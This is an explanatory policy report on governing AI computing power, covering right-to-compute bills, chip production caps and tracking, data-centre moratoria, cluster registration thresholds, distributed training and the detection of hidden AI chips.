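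Ohio's right-to-compute bill cleared committee with amendments on 10 June 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* still showed no vote by the full House in August. The Mackinac Center, which supports such a right, says testimony against the bill concerned data centres' use of water and did not challenge the right itself. Ohio legislators have until mid-December to pass AI bills this session. Thad Claggett, the Republican who chairs the committee, is holding back several bills that would regulate AI. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that he said in November that every bill he knew of there raised problems for liberty or imposed unnecessary burdens. A legislature that shares his view can leave computing largely unregulated without passing a right to compute.

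South Carolina's version had not left its first House committee by March, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Gizmodo reports that a similar measure in Idaho also failed to leave committee.

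## Which chips could still be made and sold

A right to compute protects people who own chips or want to buy them, but doesn't oblige anyone to make them. A limit on production would affect every buyer, including those a law like Montana's protects. Article VI of MIRI's draft provides for an optional annual cap, a halt to production at factories that inspectors cannot monitor, and the tracking of new chips. Its notes discuss a complete ban. Other proposals would allow only chips unsuited to training, or restrict powerful gaming cards.

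### What makes a chip an AI chip

Each of these rules needs a test for which chips it covers. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, and they leave the exact definition to an annex. They think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix units, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. The speed of a chip's links to other chips is another clue. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at up to 900 gigabytes a second.

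American officials have had to keep changing their export control tests. The first test, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both very fast links and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. In 2023 they dropped the link requirement and began to consider performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also describes a later test for separate memory chips, based on bandwidth per square millimetre.

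Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, shows how these clues can conflict. It has powerful matrix units and a TPP of about 6,700, or 42% of an H100's, but it uses ordinary graphics memory and lacks the fast links. A rule based on arithmetic would therefore cover it, but one based on high-bandwidth memory would not. TechRadar's *Are we seeing the first signs of Nvidia abandoning PC gamers?* reports a leaker's claim in October that Nvidia was diverting the card's processors to AI boards. If that is true, the same processor can be a gaming chip or an AI chip, depending on the board it is mounted on.

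A phone chip is easier to classify. Recent iPhone chips have matrix units too, but they perform only about 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it would take about 57 of them, exchanging data over a wireless network, to match one H100. A test based only on matrix units would cover most new smartphones, but a test based on memory or links would exclude them. MIRI's draft doesn't treat phone chips as AI chips, but members would still need authorisation to sell non-member countries any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the main processor in any recent phone.

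The hardest case is a chip sold for inference that its owner later uses for training. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which suits it to running models. Two thousand H20s at half their rated speed could still reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and adjusting it based on the results, and the attempts are inference.

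Scher and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by measuring clusters instead of individual chips. Under their draft, 38 RTX 5090s in one place would count as a cluster above the limit, whatever Nvidia called them. This works for regulating owners, but factories make single chips, so a production rule still needs a definition that applies to individual chips.

### Tracking every chip without a limit

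The least restrictive option would let companies make as many AI chips as they could sell, provided inspectors could track each one from the factory to a declared data centre. Processor and memory makers, the firms that package and assemble their products, and buyers would have to do the work this requires. Buyers could also no longer keep a large cluster wherever they liked.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today because so few companies make the essential parts. Barnett also thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for tracking shipments as highly ready and the technology for inspecting factories as medium, meaning it still needs significant work.

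Chip inspectors would have a harder job than those who monitored missile factories under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, because it is hard to tell what a chip can do by looking at it. A missile is hard to hide in a small van, and the treaty's inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a plant.

Tracking alone would reduce the world's computing only slightly, but it would let the stock of chips keep growing. If a country with 2 million H100-equivalents expelled the inspectors, it could in principle perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten minutes. Each year of growth would increase what such a country could do before others reacted.

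### A cap near replacement

Article VI's annual cap would limit this growth. Scher and colleagues would set it high enough to allow the replacement of ageing chips and a modest expansion for approved uses, but low enough to prevent stockpiling.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cap on chip production could work. Governments would agree on a total and divide it among their manufacturers, who would need licences. Factories would record every batch of wafers, and inspectors would compare the records with output and shipments. A company that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence or be cut off from chipmaking machines and design software.

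The paper's main model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs according to estimated legitimate need. Officials can estimate how many patients need a painkiller, but estimating how much computing the world needs is much harder. The paper also cites OPEC, the oil producers' group, which is a less encouraging comparison because its members often exceed their quotas.

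Chips would still need to be tracked under a cap, as an example shows. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total sold by the end of 2025, and each lasts five years. If their ages are evenly spread, owners need 4 million replacements a year. If 1% of those went missing, someone could connect the 40,000 chips with fast links. At half their rated speed, each chip would perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

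A loss of 1% is not an extreme assumption. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about 3% of all capacity sold, although nobody was tracking those chips from the factory. To lose no more than 16 of the 4 million replacements, the authorities would have to account for all but four in every million.

At the late-2025 rate, the main designers would sell about 18 million H100-equivalents a year, and a 1% leak would be 180,000. Capping production at 4 million would cut both output and the expected leak by 78%, but the remaining 40,000 would still be enough for forbidden training.

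Chips do not wear out at the steady rate the example assumes, because capacity tripled during 2025 and about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If every chip lasted exactly five years, a flat cap of 4 million a year would let the total rise to about 29 million by the end of 2029, then fall back to 20 million in 2030. To keep the total steady, the council would have to change the cap from year to year.

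The council would also have to decide whether a cap applies to the number of chips or to their total computing capacity, because Article VI doesn't specify. If it applied to the number, manufacturers would have a strong reason to make each chip more powerful, though the draft's separate ban on research into more efficient chip designs would limit how much they could do so.

### Halting factories that nobody can inspect

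The halt in Article VI would also cover factories that could be monitored but were not yet. Production could resume once the technical body approved the monitoring arrangements. No factory has such arrangements today, so the rule, read literally, would stop AI chip production everywhere on the first day. At the late-2025 rate, each month of delay would keep about 1.5 million H100-equivalents off the market.

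After that, the rule would mainly affect countries that refused inspection. China would have to open its own factories to inspection, and inspectors answering to Washington and Beijing would have to work in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. That could be harder than any technical part of the plan.

The restriction could leave other products mostly unaffected. Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, and that inspectors can easily tell the two apart, so a plant could keep making smartphone chips. Someone would still have to check that it was not also making AI chips.

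Officials would also have to look for secret factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of making leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. If better algorithms let developers use simpler chips, smaller factories would become useful too, but they would still be easier to find than the small clusters of chips that could then do the same training.

### Banning all new AI chips

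Scher and colleagues consider a complete ban a fallback in case governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. Barnett and colleagues develop the idea into a separate plan, which they call a chip production moratorium. A major advantage is that rival countries could confirm from outside that a factory is closed, using satellite images and data on its electricity use. They rate the technology for this as highly ready, and readier than the technology for inspecting a working factory.

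Satellites can verify a ban on making AI chips only if the whole factory closes. If a plant stops making AI chips but continues to make phone chips, inspectors have to go inside to confirm that it is obeying. Governments would have to choose between a ban that is easy to check and one that spares other products. Stopping the packaging lines that join processors to high-bandwidth memory might be a useful compromise, since nearly all high-end AI chips pass through one company's packaging process.

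According to the paper, one country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, because chip factories are expensive, large and fragile. Stopping factories in another country would presumably mean cutting off their supplies or attacking them.

A ban would gradually take away existing AI services as well as future ones. If chips last five years, the 20 million H100-equivalents in the example would all be out of use by the end of 2030. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer if they couldn't replace them, but hospitals and businesses would still have less computing each year.

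A moratorium would delay dangerous AI, but probably not by decades unless governments restricted research too. Barnett and colleagues suggest that it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without rules on existing chips or research, which seems too optimistic. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips could do as much in a little over four years as a stock 100 times as large could do now. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past improvements developers could have made under various limits on hardware or computing, and concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

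### Allowing only chips that are bad at training

Another approach would let factories make chips for running finished models but not chips that can train new ones efficiently. People could keep using AI services, but developers of new models would lose their supply of training chips. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of this kind of hardware as medium. Governments would still need to inspect chip designs and factories, and check that nobody had altered the chips afterwards.

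The most restricted chip would have one model's weights fixed permanently in its circuits. Most customers would dislike that today, because companies release better models every few months. Under a long halt, the permitted models would change little, so the disadvantage would be smaller. A capable model on such a chip could still do AI research, because that also uses inference.

Nvidia's earlier attempts to make gaming cards worse at mining cryptocurrency suggest that less drastic limits are hard to maintain. In February 2021, during a shortage of gaming cards, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would run at about half speed when mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people then earned by performing calculations. The company wanted to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, it accidentally released software that removed the limit. It extended the limiter to other cards that May,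 but miners gradually found ways around it, and a year later they could recover full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which ended Ethereum miners' demand for the cards.

The limiter reduced mining for a time, but only among people who had not yet found a way around it. Opponents of a limit on AI training would be richer. Training would also be harder to limit than Ethereum mining, which was one specific calculation, because training uses much of the same arithmetic as inference.

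The other attempt resulted from the American export rules of October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, which had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100 but did AI arithmetic nearly as fast. They were legal because the rule applied only to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links. DeepSeek was still able to train V3, the model from which it made R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months, though the slower links may have made the work harder.

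The United States banned those chips in 2023, and Nvidia produced the H20, which had fast links and memory but was much slower at arithmetic. In April 2025 officials restricted the H20 too, citing its memory and links. In less than three years, they had gone from restricting one combination of features to almost the opposite one. Any legal definition of an inference chip would probably need similar revisions. Limits on the size of linked clusters, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes for high-risk training, might last longer because they depend less on the design of any one chip.

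### Limiting powerful gaming cards

Export rules already restrict some gaming cards. The RTX 4090 exceeded the TPP limit in the 2023 rules, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. No comparable rule stops Americans from buying the RTX 4090.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours exempting powerful gaming cards over registering them or banning their sale to consumers. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips and may offer better value, but governments could not realistically recall the cards people already own. Restricting new cards would do little to stop a criminal who could use an old one, and this small benefit would probably not justify the effects on trade and access to computing.

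The argument is persuasive about people who buy one or two cards, but weaker about bulk buyers if a cap makes AI chips scarce. A company that couldn't get data-centre chips might buy thousands of gaming cards instead, and Nvidia might gladly make more of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that pooling gaming cards for training would cause major problems for inspectors, and that preventing it could seriously harm privacy.

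MIRI's draft exempts small owners but would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 5090s would exceed that amount, so governments could end up recording purchases by a small film studio or a keen hobbyist. Direct limits on consumer hardware would go further, since shops would have to check buyers and someone would have to track second-hand sales. Barnett and colleagues give such limits their lowest readiness rating. The limits would hurt gamers, students and small laboratories, many of whom use these cards because they cannot afford an H100.

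The market is already making these cards harder to get. TechRadar reported that by October the RTX 5090 cost nearly $10,000 from American resellers and major shops had none. UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* cites an industry forum report, which Nvidia has not confirmed, that the company would reduce supplies to gaming-card makers by 20–30% from November to January.

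### The cost of scarcity

A cap of 4 million H100-equivalents would cut production by 14 million a year from its late-2025 rate. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, those chips would be worth roughly $440 billion. The true figure would be lower because newer chips provide more computing for the money, but the industry's loss would still be large. *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) quotes a projection that the five largest data-centre companies would spend over $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

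Chipmakers might not bear most of that loss, because they could charge more for what they were allowed to sell. The current memory shortage shows how large such a price rise can be. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level. A government that capped chip production could recover some of the extra profit by auctioning the quotas.

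Poorer buyers would probably suffer most. The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7% this year, to $586, and shipments to fall 14%, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC expects a much steeper fall for phones costing less than $200, from 533 million shipped in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Similarly, if AI chips became scarce, the largest companies could outbid universities and small firms unless the authorities reserved some chips for them.

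A limit on AI chips could make phones and ordinary computers cheaper. Long-term contracts and AI orders take up about half of memory makers' available capacity, and IDC expects the memory shortage to last until at least the second half of 2028. If AI chip production fell by 78%, manufacturers could use much of that capacity for other products. The shortage shows how costly scarcity can be, but also that unlimited AI chip production raises prices for people who never buy an AI chip.

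### Moratoria on new data centres

A cap on chips is still a proposal, but many American communities already limit the data centres that house them. New York became the first state to do so on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for up to a year for new data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. The pause will end once the state completes its environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but it had still not reached the governor on 2 December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

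Local voters have been even less welcoming to data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that voters in ten states chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Many cap electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Hollis, Maine, will vote on a moratorium on 8 December, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026).

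Most of these rules are about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and would do little to prevent dangerous training. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a site at the usual local limit could hold about 25,000 of them. Running at half their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours.

Companies can also build elsewhere. Getlen reports plans for 98,633 megawatts of new data centres in Texas, ten times the amount planned in New York. A state that turns data centres away gives up some jobs and tax revenue but avoids the strain on its grid. Virginia's legislative auditors estimate that the industry supports 74,000 jobs there and adds $9.1 billion a year to the economy. They also expect the state's demand for power to double within ten years if nothing limits it.

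A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. It would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Since most new AI computing capacity goes to the United States, a pause could seriously slow the industry's growth. But factories could keep making chips and sell more of them abroad, and American companies could still put faster chips into their existing buildings.

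## How small a cluster must be registered

Only people whose clusters exceed a certain size must register them, so that threshold largely determines how many owners have to deal with inspectors.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these buildings contain no AI chips, and the count misses some private server rooms. Even so, lowering the registration threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 could cover more than 20 times as many sites.

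Sales figures put an upper limit on the number of clusters that a 16-chip registration threshold would cover. Owners other than the five largest hold nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 360,000 clusters of 16 chips but fewer than 60 clusters of 100,000. The real number of small clusters must be far lower than 360,000, because many of those chips are in large data centres.

### Where the figure of 16 comes from

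MIRI's draft agreement sets the line at 16 H100-equivalents to fit its limits on training, which require approval above 10²² FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁴. At half its rated speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The rest is simple arithmetic:

- Sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- They reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
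- They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 63 million seconds, or two years.

An owner just below the registration threshold could therefore do a run that needs approval in little more than a week, without anyone knowing. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They mainly want to make banned runs impractically slow on unregistered clusters. The firm with 200 H100s could finish a banned run in two months.

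The figure fits less well with the draft's third limit, which bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in 73 days. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them, so this may be the easiest of the three limits to break with undeclared chips.

The draft counts chips together if they share a building, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job over a network. Nvidia commonly sells H100s in servers of eight, so an owner could keep at most two servers undeclared.

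Smaller clusters are harder to find, so a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. But Scher and colleagues admit that officials might have to lower it to eight chips. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could do that immediately, and someone with ten chips could suddenly have to declare them. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

The researchers also describe a more gradual start, which their draft does not adopt. Governments could gather clusters above 100,000 chips in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors would have time to prepare, but a dishonest government could use the delay to hide chips.

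### What other plans would allow

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight plans they compared. Some apply to the total FLOP in a training run and others to FLOP per second. With a limit on FLOP per second, an owner can work out before any training begins whether to register.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest a lower threshold than their colleagues' draft. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they would forbid anyone from keeping more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. Eight H100s would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

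| Plan | Total FLOP: ban above | Total FLOP: approval or licence above | FLOP per second: ban above | FLOP per second: monitoring or licence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ (about 5,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ (about 50 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ (about 50,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ (about 500 H100s) |
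| Yudkowsky and Soares | None | None | None | 8 leading chips of 2024 |

The chip numbers in brackets are based on the H100's full 8-bit speed and would double for 16-bit calculations. On either basis, the firm with 200 H100s would be monitored under MIRI's draft and need a licence under Miotti's plan, but Aguirre's plan would not cover it.

Aguirre's two lower limits do not fit together very well. Training needs a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, but a cluster just too slow to need one could reach that total in less than eight months at half speed. Under Miotti's plan, a cluster just below the limit would take more than six years. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no cluster size, perhaps because they expect the chips to stop after a fixed amount of computation.

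The United States has tried a much higher threshold. Ansari describes a 2023 executive order that required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. That much computing power takes about 50,000 H100s, more than 3,000 times MIRI's figure. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

### How better algorithms move the line

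The strictest ban in the table sets a limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. Better algorithms could reduce the computing needed by that factor in 6.3 years at the low rate that Barnett cites (threefold a year), or in 1.7 years at the high rate (sixtyfold a year). Each figure is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate.

After such a fall, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁷ now. Miotti and Aguirre would have to lower their bans to MIRI's present level to block the same models. MIRI would have an even harder problem, because a single H100 could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-FLOP models in under 12 days.

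A registration line that kept covering the same abilities would reach ordinary people's equipment at very different times under the two rates:

| Change | Computing needed falls 3-fold a year | Computing needed falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold fall in the computing needed | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| The line falls from 16 H100s to one | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| The line falls to one RTX 5090 gaming card | 3.3 years | 11 months |

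The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure is a historical average for language models. The sixtyfold figure comes from Scher's study of how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached. These developers may be learning from stronger models' answers as well as using better algorithms, so the higher rate might not last if a halt stopped everyone from building stronger models.

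A public contest gives a figure near the low end. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. In about two years, 82 separate improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, a speedup of nearly sixfold a year. Some of the gain probably came from keeping the chips busier, which does not reduce the number of calculations. Methods that help a small model also may not help a large one.

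### Faster progress in 2026

Progress seems to have accelerated in OpenAI's recent models. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 of them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

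For comparison, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once its models scored below 0.8.

This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more chips. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. In that case, part of the jump may be a one-off. The data fit this explanation fairly well, since GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

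OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and automation only in part, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. A regulator deciding how quickly to lower a threshold would need to know each model's loss and how much computing went into it.

### Training across distant sites

A registration threshold works best if large training runs need many chips in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that newer methods weaken this assumption by cutting traffic between chips a thousandfold or more. Each site typically trains its own copy of the model for a while before sharing its adjustments, instead of sharing after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, a thousandfold reduction would cut traffic from 200 gigabytes a step to an average of 200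 megabytes, which a fast home connection could carry in about two seconds.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computing power. A register can cover a company that links several large data centres, but it is much less useful against a project whose contributors each own a few chips.

The largest decentralised run that Barnett cites trained a model called Covenant-72B over the internet in 2026. The model has 72 billion weights, seven times as many as the start-ups' earlier models. By a common rule of thumb, training a model that size takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the run was probably close to the level that MIRI would ban, though far smaller than leading companies' runs.

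Training a model across distant sites seems to waste little computing. The start-up Prime Intellect reported in 2024 that its chips were busy 83% of the time while training a 10-billion-weight model on three continents, and 96% when all the sites were in the United States. These figures don't include any extra training needed because copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

One response is to limit memory as well as speed. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the total for 16 H100s. Common training methods need about 16 bytes for each weight, so a cluster at the limit could hold a model with about 80 billion weights while training it. Covenant-72B would just fit, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need about eight times the memory. Fewer of the newer chips would be needed to reach the limit. Ten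 H200s exceed it, though they are only about as fast at arithmetic as ten H100s.

Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or use intelligence agencies to find the operations. Watching internet traffic would extend monitoring well beyond people who own AI chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that some developers may arrange their hardware to avoid any registration rule, so governments also need ways to detect and prevent this.

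### Whether computing is the right measure

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that FLOP thresholds track danger well enough to be useful. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or use tools, and a specialised model in a field such as biology may be dangerous even if it took little computing to train. She expects fixed thresholds to fail, and recommends adjusting thresholds as models change and combining them with other measures of risk.

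Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had published a limited defence of thresholds two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that the amount of computing used in training is an imperfect guide to risk. But they argue that a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it, which is much harder with a model's abilities. They would use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and rely on other evidence to decide what precautions each model needs.

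This is a good defence of a register, because the owner of a harmless cluster above the threshold may only have to fill in a form. The argument is less convincing for MIRI's ban, under which a training run above the threshold is usually prohibited. Officials could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but a developer of general-purpose models could not expect an exception.

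The EU uses a computing threshold roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess that risk and report serious incidents. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, because the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months.

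MIRI expects to lower its limits over time because it wants to block a particular level of ability, which takes less and less computing power to reach. The EU wants to single out the most advanced models, which keep getting larger. Both aims are sensible, but a government has to choose between them before it can say whether an old threshold is too high or too low.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers use a model's loss, along with other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until their safety methods improved. Such limits would automatically account for better algorithms. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, considers loss a much better measure than computing power alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

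However, loss reflects only pretraining, and thezvi notes that scores are hard to compare because models differ in their training data and in how they divide up text. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that its drawbacks would need correcting before it could serve as a limit. Loss also can't replace a register, because officials can measure it only for models they know about. To look for undisclosed models, they would still need to know who had the chips.

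### Whether governments must restrict research too

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they worry about sudden advances as well as the steady threefold trend. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that no registration threshold would cover it.

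The draft would forbid people to fund, publish or teach prohibited research. It would also use mid-sized training runs, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, to check compliance. Developers could use only approved techniques in these runs, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing prohibited research. Inspectors could also see whether models of a given size were becoming more capable, and lower the thresholds if they were.

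A research ban could be useful even if it worked imperfectly. If it reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a thousandfold improvement would take 17 years instead of six. However, a single important discovery could undo much of that delay if it leaked, because other developers could easily copy it.

Not all precedents for restricting research are encouraging. The United States has restricted nuclear weapons information since 1946, and biologists agreed in 1975 to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. The United States also controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996. Like encryption, AI research needs no rare materials and has many civilian uses, so it would probably be harder to contain than nuclear research.

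Volunteers made the 82 improvements in the NanoGPT contest, a public project, so MIRI can take less comfort from the small number of people who matter at the leading companies. The volunteers' methods may do little for the largest models, but they could greatly help someone with 16 chips. To keep a low registration threshold effective, governments might have to police hobbyists' ideas as well as the companies' laboratories.

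Whether that is necessary depends largely on how long the threshold must last. At the low rate of progress, the computing needed falls ninefold in two years, and 16 chips could then match a present-day 10²⁴-FLOP model in under three months. At the high rate, it falls 3,600-fold, and the same chips could do so in about five hours. A two-year halt might survive without a research ban if progress is slow, but not if it is fast. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be needed for any halt longer than a few months. A government that only wants to know who has large clusters can revise its threshold every year instead.

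Barnett's warning about AI systems doing the research themselves may already be coming true. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of this year's acceleration in Anthropic's models. A register might not help inspectors find such research, because a finished model capable of it might run on a cluster too small to require registration.

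## Whether hidden computing can be found

To find unregistered chips, officials need some outward sign, such as heat, a steady electricity load, an invoice or a tip from a worker. Under MIRI's draft, they would have to find clusters as small as just over 16 H100-equivalents, so Scher and colleagues propose combining almost every available source, from supply-chain records and power monitoring to challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

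### Three tasks for the authorities

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping owners from misusing chips in monitored facilities, making sure that new chips go only to those facilities, and finding existing chips anywhere else. They then consider how much harder each task becomes as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the authorities could keep control of monitored chips even if the number became quite small, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building if every other check fails. Governments could also control new chips, if necessary by halting production at a handful of factories. But nobody can switch off a machine they don't know about, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

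Of the eight plans compared, six would use satellites and five would protect whistleblowers, but none includes an estimate of how small a site these methods could find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. Their analysis doesn't cover gaming cards or legal limits on the search.

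### Satellite and aerial images

An AI data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling. Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
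|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites stands out because it needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

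The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

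Four misses are not much evidence. A program that could spot half of all small sites would miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better tools. They don't report how often the program misidentified other buildings as data centres, which would matter a great deal in a nationwide search.

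Public researchers have become much better at locating large sites. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten credited Epoch AI with locating 15% of the world's leading AI chips. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of deployed AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%.

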